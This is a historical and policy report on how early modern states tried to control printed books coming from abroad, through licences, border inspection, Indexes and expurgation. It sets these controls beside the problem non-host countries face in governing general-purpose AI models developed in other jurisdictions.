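# Governing an information technology made abroad, from early modern printing to AI

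## What does it mean to govern a technology that is made abroad?

A government that wants to limit the harm a product can do usually starts with the maker, whose workshop it can license, inspect, tax or close. It loses these powers when the maker works under another government, but the product still arrives and people still use it. Many European rulers faced this problem with printed books from the late fifteenth century onwards. Most governments face it today with general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which firms can build into many products.

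Henry VIII of England is an early case. He granted patents to favoured printers and regulated the trade at home, but controversial works still "seeped in from abroad" (Robertson 2009, *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*). In 1529 he drew up a list of forbidden books. He had no power over the foreign printers, only over the people who carried, sold and read their books in England.

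*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar position for places as different as Japan, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union. Each must govern AI models built elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax". One of its examples is sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can generate it depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning, but people may generate it wherever the model is available.

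In this report, a host country is one where a technology's main producers are based, so the state can license, inspect or tax them. A non-host country uses the technology but has no authority over its main producers. A country can be both at once. Sixteenth-century France had two of Europe's three main publishing centres, Paris and Lyon, but no authority over the Calvinist presses of Geneva.

### Three points of control

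A state can intervene when someone produces a technology, when it enters the country, or when people use it there. EHNE, an online encyclopaedia of European history, has early modern examples of all three.

Governments controlled production by limiting the number of authorised printers, and most also required approval of a text before anyone printed it, which is called pre-publication censorship. The French crown tied approval to a commercial reward called the privilege, which gave one publisher the exclusive right to print a work once officials had examined it. The largest firms had the most to gain from this system and thus a reason to keep its rules. Controlling production is attractive because one decision applies to every copy. But this control ends at the border and can backfire. As EHNE points out, states helped booksellers in the Swiss cantons and the Dutch Republic by censoring their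 own printers.

Control at entry meant watching shipments of books in border towns and ports. An inspector there has full legal power over the goods, as long as they pass through a place he is watching and he can tell what they are.

Control of use applies after that, to sale, possession and reading. Police seized stocks of forbidden works, and courts prosecuted booksellers and pedlars. In Spain the Inquisition required booksellers to keep inventories and, from 1614, to submit them every year. The state has the most authority at this stage but also the most work, because there are far more sellers and readers than printers. For AI, the comparable targets are deployers, the organisations that use a system, such as banks, hospitals or ministries.

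A non-host country can also ask the host to act on its behalf. Foreign governments did this with the Dutch Republic, where most censorship followed complaints from other powers. Their requests achieved little because authority in the Republic was so decentralised. Such a request is still the only lawful way for one state to have an unwilling producer in another state searched or arrested. This is because of the legal distinction between making a rule and enforcing it.

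### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers divide a state's authority over people and events into separate powers. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists three: to prescribe, or make law that applies to certain persons, property or conduct; to adjudicate, mostly through courts; and to enforce, mostly through police. A state may have the power to make law that applies to a foreigner abroad without having the power to enforce it there.

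The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, a dispute between France and Turkey that followed a collision at sea. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that states have "a wide measure of discretion" in applying their laws to people and acts outside their territory. It also held that, without a special permission in custom or treaty, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State". Ryngaert reports in *International jurisdiction law* that the second holding, which limits enforcement, has been a basic part of the law ever since. The first holding is more permissive than state practice. States justify a rule about conduct abroad by some recognised link, such as the person's nationality or a threat to the state's security.

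Another possible link is the effect of foreign conduct inside the country. Many states apply their competition law to foreign cartels that raise prices for local buyers. Transnational Litigation Blog counts effects as an established basis for making rules. Ryngaert is warier, treating effects as a stretched version of territorial authority and noting that such claims have caused clashes, notably between the United States and the EU. This disagreement matters less for a non-host country than it might seem, because the harder problem comes later.

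Suppose a country requires every AI developer whose model its citizens use to report serious accidents within three days. It can probably defend the rule, since the accidents happen on its soil. But if a developer abroad ignores the rule, the country cannot send officers to search the developer's offices, seize its records or arrest its managers. Unless the developer's home country helps, or the developer has staff, money or customers in the country that made the rule, the rule may remain what Ryngaert calls "dead-letter".

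Customers are the most useful of these. A state can attach conditions to importing a product or supplying a service on its own territory, and so influence a business that operates mostly elsewhere. The EU did this with data protection by requiring American technology companies that wanted European users to meet European standards. When firms apply the EU standard everywhere to keep access to the EU market, the result is known as the Brussels effect. It depends on having a market that firms would hate to lose. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer argue in *Global AI Governance* that only a handful of states, which they call "regulatory oligarchs", can effectively enforce their digital rules abroad. The three authors are much more hopeful about rules for local deployers, because a state can punish a company inside its borders without anyone else's cooperation.

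The line between home and abroad is less clear online than it was in 1927. Some states now order internet companies to hand over data they control but store on foreign servers, and Ryngaert considers it unsettled whether international law allows this. But the company must still have some presence or business in the country that issues the order.

Early modern rulers did not have this vocabulary, but they faced the same practical difficulty, and the way people made and sold books made it worse.

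### The press and the book trade

A printing shop needed metal type, ink, paper, a press and a few trained people. Compositors set the text letter by letter and locked the type into a heavy frame. One worker inked it with leather-covered balls. Another laid a sheet of paper, dampened the night before, over the type and pulled a bar that pressed a wooden block onto the sheet. According to the Library of Congress' *Before Control-P* (2025), a team repeated this about every fifteen seconds, printing roughly 250 sheets an hour. In a twelve-hour day, the team could print 750 copies of 16 pages of a medium-sized book, and a 350-page book took about a month.

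The average printing shop employed around half a dozen people. Some were much larger, such as Christophe Plantin's in Antwerp, which had 16 presses and 150 men at its height. But a small shop was enough to enter the business, and skilled workers could leave one town and set up in another. Within fifty years of the first presses, every major city in Europe had a printing shop.

Selling the books was harder than printing them. Shaw (2019), in *The Book Trade Comes of Age*, divides the cost of an edition into overheads, labour and paper, and finds that printers could save the most by reducing the page and type size, which used less paper. Plantin's 1565 edition of the Roman satirists Juvenal and Persius took ten sheets a copy. A smaller edition the next year took six, and one from his Leiden office twenty years later took two and a half. Smaller books were cheaper and presumably easier to carry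 past an inspector.

A printer had to pay for a whole edition before most of it sold, and there were often too few buyers nearby to take all the copies. Heijting's *1460*, a chapter on the early Dutch trade, gives this as the reason dealers looked across borders from the start. Books commonly travelled as unbound sheets, which the buyer or a local bookseller had bound. Merchants packed the sheets in barrels, as they did other goods that had to stay dry. They met at large fairs, above all in Frankfurt, to place orders and settle accounts. Foreign books were therefore an ordinary part of commerce, and a forbidden book could travel among thousands that nobody objected to.

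How far an edition could sell depended on its language. Three-quarters of the books published in the fifteenth century were in Latin, which educated people read all over Europe, and Shaw notes that scholarly works in Latin needed an international market to recover their costs. By the end of the sixteenth century, more than half of new books were in vernacular languages. For many languages, this shift probably favoured printers at home. French was the major exception, because it had many readers inside France and, later, many outside it.

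Geneva lay just outside the territory of the French crown, and sharing a language with France helped its printing industry grow. It was an unimportant printing town in the 1530s, but by the 1550s it was the centre of a Calvinist publishing industry. The distinguished Paris printer Robert Estienne had moved there by then to continue work on the Bible that had angered the Catholic authorities. By Calvin's death in 1564, printers had issued seventeen French editions of his main theological work.

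The Dutch Republic later played the same role on a larger scale. Hoftijzer, in *The Dutch Republic, Centre of the European Book Trade*, attributes its success to weak control and to waves of immigrants who brought labour and skill. Many were Huguenots, French Protestants who left after their king withdrew toleration in 1685. The publishers among them did well because French was replacing Latin as Europe's common language, according to Bibliopolis, a handbook of Dutch book history. Bibliopolis' *1725* records that Dutch firms were often the first to publish Voltaire, Diderot and Rousseau in the eighteenth century.

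By then an arc of towns from Amsterdam to Avignon was printing for French readers. The publishers there "were not subject to French law", the historian Robert Darnton told Publishers Weekly (2018). Their books were illegal in France for two reasons, according to *The Business of Books*, Andrew Pettegree's History Today review of Darnton's work. Some were seditious or immoral in the eyes of the authorities. Others were respectable works of history, theology or science that infringed a French publisher's exclusive right, so a customs officer who stopped a shipment might be protecting a Paris firm's income rather than the faith.

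### How AI models are made and how they reach a country

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers train it by having computers process huge quantities of text and other data and adjust the weights step by step until the model performs well. When the trained model is run, the weights stay fixed, and a computer uses them to turn a user's request into an answer. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power over a long period, but answering one request takes very little by comparison, and a computer in another country can do it.

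This division matters for government because training largely fixes what a model can do, and every system built on the model inherits those capabilities. Schwab and colleagues stress that the capabilities are also hard to see from any one application, since the same model may power both a tutoring service and a tool for writing software. A deployer can adjust a model through fine-tuning, a smaller round of extra training for a particular job. Hacker and colleagues compare the effort to ordinary software development and observe that it blurs the line between developers and deployers. But fine-tuning gives the deployer's government no say over the original training.

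A foreign model can reach users by three routes.

The most familiar way to use a foreign AI model is through a hosted service, which runs on the provider's computers and which people reach over the internet. The provider keeps the weights and can change or withdraw the model at any time. The computers and the company may both be entirely outside the user's country.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can then download, copy and run them without the developer's help. The developer cannot recall these copies, even if a court orders it to.

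People often use AI as a feature of another product, such as a summary button in office software or the assistant on a bank's website. The company that sells the product may be local and easy to regulate. But the product still relies on a model that is either hosted abroad or run from downloaded weights, and the customer may not know which.

### Which countries host the developers

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of capability. The most capable models come mostly from the United States and China. Schwab and colleagues identify non-hosts, the jurisdictions with no frontier developer, by training compute, which is the total number of calculations used to train a model. A jurisdiction is a non-host if, as of 30 July 2026 and according to published outside estimates, no company headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model using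 more than 10^26 operations. They take that threshold from California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025.

France and Canada are the borderline cases. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but the estimates put both companies below the threshold. Hacker and colleagues, writing earlier and without a numerical threshold, named France alongside the United States and China as a home of the most advanced AI companies. The classification clearly depends partly on the number chosen. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk". That is a tenth of the Californian figure, and a test set at that level might classify countries differently.

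The stricter test seems better here. France can inspect and tax Mistral, which has some value, but this gives it no power over the American and Chinese models that its citizens and companies also use.

Schwab and colleagues limit the term "AI middle powers" to places with enough market size, regional influence or regulatory activity to affect how companies deploy models. "Non-host country" is broader and also covers small and poor states whose markets any developer could give up with little loss. These states have the most difficulty enforcing their rules.

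Non-host countries can govern only a technology's entry and use, and otherwise depend on whatever help a host will give. The history of printing can partly show how much these powers are worth, but historians disagree about whether inspectors at the border and in bookshops kept foreign books from readers, why they might have succeeded in Spain but not in France, and how much the effort harmed printers and scholars at home. With AI, it is uncertain whether countries have similar powers at all. A hosted service may not pass through anything like a border town, where it could be inspected, and a developer in the United States or China may not change a model because a law in Kenya or Brazil requires it. If the developer would not, it is unclear how much protection a country can get from rules that bind only its own banks, hospitals and ministries.

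## What rules did early modern states set for foreign books?

Import rules for books mostly grew out of the rules for domestic printers. Governments that already controlled who could print, and what, found that titles they had refused to allow were arriving in barrels from abroad. They responded with rules for merchants, carriers, customs clerks and eventually readers. Some of these laws are very detailed, down to the hour at which inspectors had to open a crate. They are good evidence of what governments wanted, but much weaker evidence of what actually happened.

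### Control over printers at home

France's book code of 1723 describes the procedure for a new book. The applicant gave a copy of the text to the chancellor or the keeper of the seals, the ministers responsible for royal justice, and a censor examined it. If the censor approved, the applicant received letters under the great seal. He had to enter them in the register of the Paris guild within three months and print them in the book, along with the censor's approval. The printed text had to match the examined copy, including the preface and the tables. He also had to hand over eight free copies before the book went on sale, including one for the censor. A pamphlet of up to two sheets needed only permission from the head of the Paris police.

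French censors had a general duty to condemn whatever challenged the Crown, the Church or conventional morality, but no other formal instructions, according to Seaward's *The French Government and the Policing of the Extra-Territorial Print Trade, 1770-1789* (2013). One censor notoriously passed the Koran because he saw no threat to Christian principles in it. Officials also gave "tacit permission" to books that were too doubtful for a privilege but not bad enough to ban. Even so, EHNE calculates that more than a third of the works submitted between 1706 and 1788 received no explicit authorisation.

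Few royal officials knew the printing trade firsthand, so the crown relied on the guild. *Commentary on the book trade regulations of 1618* (Rideau, 2010) recounts that the booksellers, printers and binders of Paris asked for firmer statutes after the upheavals of the later sixteenth century, and that the king granted them in 1618. Under the code of 1723, the guild's five elected officers, a syndic and four assistants, had to visit every printing shop in Paris at least once every three months. They listed the presses, the type, the workers and the books in progress, and sent the list to the police. Each master paid thirty sous per visit.

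In England the Stationers' Company, the London book trade guild chartered by the crown in 1557, did the same work. In the mid-1580s Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges, confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge. Its decree of July 1637, reproduced in Rushworth's *The Star Chamber on printing, 1637*, named the twenty master printers who could work alongside the royal and university printers. Each had to put up a bond of £300 against printing anything unlicensed. In the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, Parliament kept the number of master printers at twenty and divided licensing by subject. Senior judges licensed law books, the secretaries of state licensed history and politics, and the heralds licensed books on coats of arms. The archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London licensed almost everything else.

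None of these rules applied to printers in Geneva or Amsterdam. A privilege gave its holder a monopoly only where the ruler who granted it had courts.

Legislators tried to regulate printing abroad. The decree of 1637 and the Act of 1662 forbade anyone to print seditious books in "the parts beyond the Seas", and the French code forbade publishers to have privileged works printed outside the kingdom, on pain of a 1,500-livre fine. These clauses could be enforced against a London or Paris bookseller who ordered an edition from abroad, but not against a foreign printer who worked for foreign customers.

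The privilege was more useful for controlling imports. The 1662 Act banned anyone from importing a work if someone else held the English rights to it, with a penalty of six shillings and eightpence a copy. Half went to the crown and half to the owner of the rights, if he sued within six months. This gave private firms a reason to help the government catch illegal imports.

### Permits and searches at the border

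On 8 July 1502, before the Reformation began, Ferdinand and Isabella of Spain issued a law that required a licence to print, import or offer for sale a book in any language. They chose the examiners city by city (Bellido, Xalabarder and Casas Valles, 2011, *Commentary on the Catholic Monarchs’ Licensing Rules (1502)*). The examiners were the head judges of the royal courts in Valladolid, the archbishops in Toledo, Seville and Granada, the bishop in Burgos, and the bishop of Salamanca for both Salamanca and Zamora. After a book was printed in Spain, trained officials called *letrados* compared it with the approved manuscript for a modest fee. Anyone who sold unlicensed imports forfeited them, and they were burned publicly in the town square.

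The Inquisition had no role in this yet. Bellido and colleagues think that the early examiners focused more on a book's quality and completeness than on its theology, although the law also mentioned keeping out false and superstitious reading. Later in the century, the Inquisition took over control of foreign books and issued its own lists of forbidden titles.

The Spanish system was simple because the same permit applied to printing, importing and selling a book, wherever it came from. But while an examiner who disliked a passage in a Spanish manuscript could ask for a change before it was printed, he could only accept or refuse a foreign edition because it was already in print.

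English governments instead banned foreign books by language. Henry VIII's first list of forbidden books covered fifteen works by religious reformers. Many scholars date it to March 1529 or earlier, but Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Henrician Proclamation 1538*, follows the historian Geoffrey Elton in dating it to May 1530. Owners had fifteen days to surrender their copies to the bishop. In June, the *Proclamation against Erroneous Books (1530)* forbade the king's subjects to buy, receive or own any book in English printed overseas, "of what matter soever it be". It also covered handwritten copies, and French or Dutch versions of the books on the list.

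Language was a crude test but easy to apply, because a customs officer who could not judge theology could still recognise English. Presumably few people abroad printed in English except for readers in England. The Latin books that English scholars had to import remained legal unless they were on a list of banned books.

The English book trade had its own reasons to want foreign books kept out. According to Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, a law of 1534 ended the privileged position foreign printers had enjoyed in England since 1484 and made it an offence to import bound books. That presumably sent binding work to English shops. Henry VIII again banned the import of English texts in 1538, and in 1546 he required a royal licence for any religious book printed abroad.

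Elizabeth I's government gave the Stationers' guild the job of searching cargo, for which the proclamations of 1530 had created no new staff. Under the Star Chamber decree of 1566, the guild's wardens or their deputies could open any pack or barrel in the ports, seize forbidden books and carry them to Stationers' Hall. Half the money from fines went to the queen and half to whoever had first seized or reported the books. Importers had to pledge money as security that they would obey.

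By 1637 the procedure was much more elaborate. An importer had to give the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London a written catalogue of the shipment before releasing any of it. Nobody could open the packs unless both a chaplain or other scholar and the master or a warden of the Stationers' Company were present. A customs officer who let a pack through early risked losing his post. English books printed abroad remained illegal, even if the same text had already appeared in England. Foreigners could not sell imported books in any language unless they were members of the Company who had grown up in the trade.

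The Act of 1662 repeated most of this and added that all imported books had to come through the port of London unless the archbishop or the bishop gave a special licence. As a small concession, London booksellers could import bound books at least ten years old if nobody had banned them. These rules ended in 1695, when Parliament let the Act lapse.

Frederick Siebert, whose history of the English press appeared in 1952, compared this system to press control in Communist Russia. McElligott (2023) reports in *The Theory and Practice of Censorship* that scholars generally believed in such strict control until relatively recently. The laws alone cannot support the comparison, because their effect depended so much on whether officials had time to enforce them. Henry's rules of 1538 gave most of the licensing to the Privy Council, the king's inner group of advisers, which Deazley describes as considerably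 overworked.

The Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of German-speaking Europe, had no customs frontier comparable to the English coast, and its princes and cities largely ran their own affairs. But it could supervise the book trade at the Frankfurt fair. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Banned books and censorship* (2023) traces the legal basis for control there to 1530, when the imperial assembly at Augsburg put the emperor in charge of supervising printing. From the second half of the sixteenth century, an imperial book commission did this work in Frankfurt, supported by one of the Empire's highest courts. Its commissioners checked the privileges that dealers relied on, collected the free copies due to the emperor and could confiscate forbidden titles.

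A fair was a sensible place to inspect books because a few men could see works from many towns there, on dates known in advance. Local censors continued to work alongside the commission, and those a few days' journey apart could differ on which imports were dangerous. Bavaria's church council checked the fair catalogues, though dealers left banned titles out of them, and inspected visiting booksellers' stock. Augsburg had many Catholics and Lutherans, and in 1598 its council told the city's three booksellers to bring in no theology except that of those two churches.

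### One crate on the road to Paris

The French code of 1723 has the most complete import procedure of all these laws. Suppose a Paris bookseller in the 1750s ordered a crate of history and theology books from a firm in Geneva.

A crate of foreign books had to carry a label saying it contained books. Books were exempt from customs duties and tolls, and a clerk who demanded money for them faced a penalty of four times the sum. The crown gave up this revenue, so its concern was what the books contained and whose rights they infringed.

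Foreign books could enter France only through Paris, Rouen, Nantes, Bordeaux, Marseille, Lyon, Strasbourg, Metz, Amiens or Lille, and the penalty for using any other route was confiscation. Lyon was the obvious choice for books coming from Geneva.

At the customs office in Lyon, clerks closed the crate with a lead seal and issued a transit pass. The carrier, or a solvent person on his behalf, signed a promise that he would present the crate in Paris with the seal on it. He had two months to send back the pass with a certificate of arrival on the reverse. Neither the clerks nor the officers of the Lyon guild were allowed to open a crate bound for Paris. A carrier who unloaded it on the outskirts of the capital or took it straight to the customer could lose his cart and horses and be fined 1,000 livres.

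In Paris he took the crate to the customs house, where the clerks would release it only on a note from the syndic or two of his assistants. They could make no exception for a person of high rank, and the code overrode a provision in the rules for the king's library. A clerk who released a crate without the note faced a fine of 500 livres and the loss of his job.

From there the crate went to the guild's chamber. At 2 p.m. on Tuesdays and Fridays, at least three of the five guild officers had to be there to open what had arrived. The bookseller handed over a signed invoice. The officers looked for works against religion, the peace of the state or good morals, and for libels on the king's subjects. They also looked for books printed in France without permission, and for pirated copies of works under a French privilege.

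If inspectors found a prohibited book, they had to seize it along with the books packed beside it and any goods used to hide it. If they found none, they certified the crate's arrival on the pass, and the bookseller signed for his books and took them away. A foreign dealer who brought his own stock to Paris could sell only to the city's booksellers, and had to finish within three weeks of the inspection.

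The inspectors were in the same trade as the people whose shipments they opened. This made them good at spotting pirated editions, but it also gave them a reason to use the inspection to get books before other buyers. The code therefore forbade them to buy anything from a shipment, or set it aside for exchange, until twenty-four hours after the inspection.

Seaward writes that officials inspected incoming crates twice, though under the text of 1723 a crate bound for Paris was opened only once. Clerks at the border checked the seal and the paperwork, and the guild in Paris opened the crate and examined the books. This division of labour seems practical, since the border clerks didn't need to know about literature. The Penn Libraries hold a separate printing of just the articles on imports, perhaps intended for the clerks and carriers who had to follow them.

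The code originally governed the Paris trade, and the crown extended it to the whole kingdom only in 1744. Provincial arrangements could be much more limited. In Caen, according to *The legislative and regulatory framework* (2020), the guild had only two officers, a syndic and an assistant. Customs and courier clerks there were supposed to give books from outside the region to any member of the trade who asked for them. The town got a formal guild chamber only in August 1777, six years before the government tightened import inspections again.

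### Rules for owners and readers

A state could also forbid people to own a book, which in principle covered every copy that had got past the inspectors. Emperor Charles V's Edict of Worms banned the reading or possession of Luther's works in 1521, and Henry VIII's proclamations of 1530 did the same in England. The dukes of Bavaria tried approving books as well as banning them, and in 1566 a Munich publisher printed a catalogue of the religious books that people were allowed to buy and own.

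To enforce a ban on possession, authorities had to ask people what they had at home. In 1569 a religious tribunal set up by the Bavarian dukes interrogated 150 suspects in Munich and found banned books in more than twenty households. According to Katholische Akademie in Bayern, Munich was the only place in Bavaria where such visits succeeded in the sixteenth century.

Readers and booksellers also had to know which books the ban covered. Popes had condemned particular works and authors since the fifteenth century, but nobody had tried to compile a full list before the Indexes, the official lists of forbidden books and authors. Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2018), in *Freedom of the Press?*, trace the first formal Index to the University of Paris, which issued it on royal authority in 1544. Its 1556 edition contained more than 500 condemnations. The University of Louvain followed in 1546 on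 the instructions of Charles V, and was also responsible for enforcing its Index. The list covered books in Latin, Flemish and French, the languages a bookseller in the Low Countries was most likely to stock. Venice, Milan and the Inquisitions of Portugal and Spain also published Indexes.

Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index in 1559. It condemned about a thousand writings, and Becker and colleagues report that more than half of these contained nothing against religion. They were listed because their authors had left the Catholic faith. Printers and booksellers objected strongly, and many scholars thought the list too restrictive. The Council of Trent, an assembly of Catholic bishops, revised it but could not agree on a final version, so a papal commission finished the work in 1564.

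The new Index came with ten general rules, which mattered at least as much as the list because they also applied to books that nobody had yet examined. The rules were somewhat milder than the policy of 1559. A book by a heretic on a subject other than religion could circulate if theologians examined and approved it. The tenth rule required anyone who brought books into a city for sale to notify officials appointed by the bishop and the inquisitor. Nobody could lend or sell a newly arrived book until these officials had seen it, unless everyone knew it was permitted. Heirs had to submit a list of the books they inherited.

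Rome held that the Index bound Catholics everywhere, whether or not their rulers accepted it, but most rulers disagreed. Portugal, Bavaria and the Spanish-ruled Low Countries adopted the Index of 1564 by edict and added titles of their own. France and most of Germany outside Bavaria did not accept it. The Spanish Inquisition adopted the Index's ten rules but never treated a Roman list as binding. A book that appeared only on the Roman list was therefore illegal in Lisbon or Munich, but its listing did not make it illegal in Lyon.

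Many listed books were useful, and Catholic scholars would have lost a whole medical handbook or edition of a Roman author if it had been banned for a few pages. Under the eighth rule of 1564, a book whose main subject was sound could circulate once theologians had removed the offending passages. This process, called expurgation, let Catholic authorities edit foreign books that they had been unable to censor before printing. Officials published lists of the passages to delete, notably at Antwerp in 1571 and in Spain in 1584. An owner or bookseller then submitted his copy to an approved reviser, who inked over the lines, pasted paper across them or cut out the leaf, and often signed the book to record the correction. Revisers had to repeat this work for every copy, whereas a censor at a printing shop could deal with a whole edition at once.

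The authorities could also permit individual readers to use restricted books. The fourth rule allowed a bishop or inquisitor to give someone written permission to read the Bible in his own language, on the advice of his priest or confessor. Theologians who had to refute Protestant books, and scholars who needed particular works, could apply for a licence to the Inquisition and later to other Church authorities. The licence usually covered named titles for a fixed period. Monasteries also kept forbidden books, sometimes in a special cupboard. The Berlin publisher Friedrich Nicolai was astonished to find the cupboard at the abbey of Banz open when he visited in 1781.

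The table groups these instruments by the point at which they applied.

| Instrument | Point of control | Who enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege and pre-publication censorship (France) | Production | Chancellor or keeper of the seals, censors, police, Paris guild |
| Limit on the number of printers (England) | Production | Stationers' Company, senior clergy, Star Chamber until 1641 |
| Licence to print, import or sell (Spain, 1502) | Production, entry and sale | Judges and bishops named for each city |
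| Ban on English-language books printed abroad | Entry; also possession under the 1530 proclamation | Bishops and royal council, later customs officers and Stationers |
| Catalogue and supervised opening of packs (England, 1637 and 1662) | Entry | Customs officers, a scholar chosen by senior clergy, Stationers |
| Imperial book commission | Wholesale trade at the Frankfurt fair | Commissioners acting for the emperor |
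| Entry towns, lead seals and inspection (France, 1723) | Entry | Customs clerks, carriers under bond, guild officers, police |
| Indexes | All three points | Universities, inquisitors and bishops, usually with a ruler's backing |
| Expurgation | Sale and possession | Theologians and revisers under Church authority |
| Reading licence | Use | Bishops, inquisitors and other Church authorities |

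## Why did banned books keep crossing borders?

Historians know most about how banned books got into eighteenth-century France, because the Société typographique de Neuchâtel, a firm in what is now Switzerland that supplied French readers, left about 50,000 letters and its account books. Historians have drawn very different conclusions from these records about how well French controls worked. But it was clear as early as the 1520s that controls on books failed partly because a printer who ran into trouble in one town could finish the job in another.

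### Printers moved to places with looser rules

English bishops had forbidden unauthorised translations of the Bible since the early fifteenth century. William Tyndale, a priest who wanted to translate the New Testament from the Greek, asked the bishop of London for support, did not get it, and left for Germany in 1524. The next year a shop in Cologne began printing his translation. Johannes Cochlaeus, a Catholic writer who was using the same printer, heard about the job from the workmen and told the city authorities, who stopped it. Tyndale escaped up the Rhine with some of the printed sheets. He found another printer in Worms, where Lutherans were strong, and by 1526 people were buying the complete New Testament in England.

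The bishop of London burned the copies he could find of William Tyndale's English New Testament. A printer in Antwerp soon reissued the book on his own initiative, presumably because it sold. English diplomats pressed the authorities in the Low Countries to destroy these copies and had some success, but new editions followed. Officials there arrested Tyndale in 1535 and executed him the next year under their own heresy laws.

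Cologne's council stopped the printing of Tyndale's book soon after learning of it, but this delayed him by months at most. Henry VIII would have needed the same help from every printing town within reach of the English Channel to prevent the book from being printed at all.

French kings faced a more settled version of the problem, because whole firms had grown up abroad to serve their subjects. Seaward describes the censors in the places where these firms worked as generally more lenient than the French ones, and neither Britain nor the Dutch Republic examined texts before printing. Neuchâtel was a small principality on the French border that belonged to the king of Prussia. The town had exercised censorship since 1733, and from 1750 it shared the work with an authority that answered to the prince, according to Inderwildi (2010), in *Acteurs et réseaux commerciaux dans la librairie d’Ancien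 Régime*. The neighbouring governments of Bern and France also kept watch, sometimes intrusively. Inderwildi finds that censorship in Avignon, a papal territory surrounded by France, was discreet and that printers and booksellers flourished under it.

Local supervision could have consequences. One of the Neuchâtel firm's original directors had to leave in 1772 over a scandal about illegal books (Curran 2013, *Beyond the Forbidden Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*). But these governments had no reason to protect the incomes of Paris publishers from piracy, the reprinting of books that were already selling well in France. Darnton (2016) writes in *The Demand for Literature in France, 1769-1789* that the foreign firms produced nearly all the works of the Enlightenment but earned most of their income from piracy.

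Foreign pirate publishers had lower costs. Paper made up half or more of an edition's cost, depending on the number of copies, and it was often cheaper outside France. The pirates also saved money by avoiding wide margins, generous spacing, illustrations and expensive type, and by not having to buy a manuscript from an author. French policy helped them too, because the Paris guild had a near monopoly on privileges for new books. A bookseller in Besançon or Bordeaux could therefore buy from Paris at Paris prices or from a Swiss firm for less. Darnton calls the provincial booksellers the "natural allies" of the foreign publishers.

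Since a privilege had no force abroad, a publisher had to request protection from each foreign government separately. In June 1649 the Jesuit scholar Athanasius Kircher, about to publish a large work on music in Rome, obtained a nine-year privilege from the Privy Council in Brussels. *Cross-Border Printing Privileges in the Seventeenth-Century Low Countries* (Lamal, 2024) attributes his request to the threat from Antwerp printers, who made a business of reissuing Roman books in smaller, cheaper formats. Such requests were less rare than historians used to think. In a survey of 5,705 Venetian privileges from 1469 to 1603, some 1,258 were for editions that also had protection from another authority.

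The foreign government could refuse, and it had its own printers to consider. In 1715 the States of Holland, the governing assembly of Amsterdam's province, stopped accepting requests from foreign publishers. Sixteen local printers had asked for the change because others kept pirating their editions.

A larger claim about relocation is that the emperor's controls at the Frankfurt fair drove the German book trade to Leipzig. The timing fits, since the imperial book commission started work in the sixteenth century, Leipzig's fair overtook Frankfurt's in the later seventeenth, and Frankfurt's had little importance by the middle of the eighteenth. The motive is also plausible, because the commissioners served a Catholic emperor and many of the dealers were Protestants who could trade at Leipzig instead.

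But Leipzig also had a book commission, which belonged to the elector of Saxony, according to Katholische Akademie in Bayern. A dealer who left Frankfurt to avoid inspection would still be inspected in Leipzig, though by a Lutheran territory that profited from the fair. Latin had made Frankfurt valuable as a meeting place for dealers from all over Europe, so Leipzig also gained as the language declined. That decline continued long after the trade had moved. Between 1740 and 1800, Latin titles fell from 27% to 4% of those advertised at the Leipzig fairs, according to figures in Burrows (2017), *Forgotten Best-Sellers of Pre-Revolutionary France*. Frankfurt's commission probably gave dealers one more reason to leave, but the dates alone can't show that it was the main one.

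### Hiding a book among other books

Forbidden books were hard to recognise in transit because they travelled as unbound sheets in bales. To check a bale thoroughly, an inspector had to work out which sheets belonged together and whether any came from a book that was not on the invoice. Even the Neuchâtel firm's own packers made mistakes, and Inderwildi describes a separate ledger in which the firm recorded customers' complaints about damaged, lost and missing sheets. An inspector with an afternoon to check several crates was unlikely to notice a few extra sheets.

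The firm packed forbidden works among innocuous ones and paid carriers known as *passeurs*, who offered a kind of "insurance", according to History Today's review of Robert Darnton's *A Literary Tour de France*. Porters on foot took some of the goods over the mountains, guiding enormous bales across rocky passes, according to a review of Darnton's work in The New York Review of Books.

The firm wrote to more than 2,300 correspondents across Europe. They included booksellers, as well as merchants and forwarding agents who passed bales along and reported which customers paid their debts. These reports were at least as important as the help with shipping, since a publisher could hardly ask a French court to make a customer pay for contraband. Darnton finds that *confiance*, or trust, was a key term in the firm's letters.

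A false imprint hid who had printed a book and where. The imprint is the line on the title page that gives those details, so an official who wanted to punish somebody would start there. Tyndale's translation of Genesis, printed in Antwerp in 1530, named a printer in Marburg, several days' journey away. Henry VIII's officials could not reach either town, but they could ban the text, and Robertson notes that the king's list of forbidden books included "the chapters of Moses called Genesis". From the later seventeenth century, hundreds of books named a fictitious publisher, Pierre Marteau of Cologne.

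The French government itself made imprints less informative. A book with a tacit permission had to appear under a false and usually foreign imprint, as Burrows (2023) explains in *The Most Popular Authors of Enlightenment France*. This let the crown tolerate a book without appearing to endorse it. But a title page marked "London" could then belong to a smuggled libel or to a book printed in Paris with a censor's knowledge. An inspector could not tell which from the page, and a bookseller caught with a smuggled libel could pretend he thought it had a tacit permission.

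### Too many rules and too few officials

Between 1700 and 1789 the French crown issued some 3,000 decrees on the print trade, or about one every eleven days. Seaward writes that they often overlapped, cancelled one another out or were open to more than one reading. The historian Robert Dawson, whose work she draws on, thinks the increasingly intricate rules overwhelmed officials and made them lenient. This seems natural, since an official who wrongly seized a book would face an angry owner with a claim to compensation or a friend at court, while one who wrongly let a book through would probably not be found out.

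The government never produced a single list of the books it objected to. The censors' vague instructions were little help to crate inspectors, who needed a definite answer. In the 1770s and 1780s the crown formally condemned an average of only 4.5 works a year. Seaward suggests that officials feared that banning a book would advertise it. If so, they could not tell inspectors what to look for without also telling readers.

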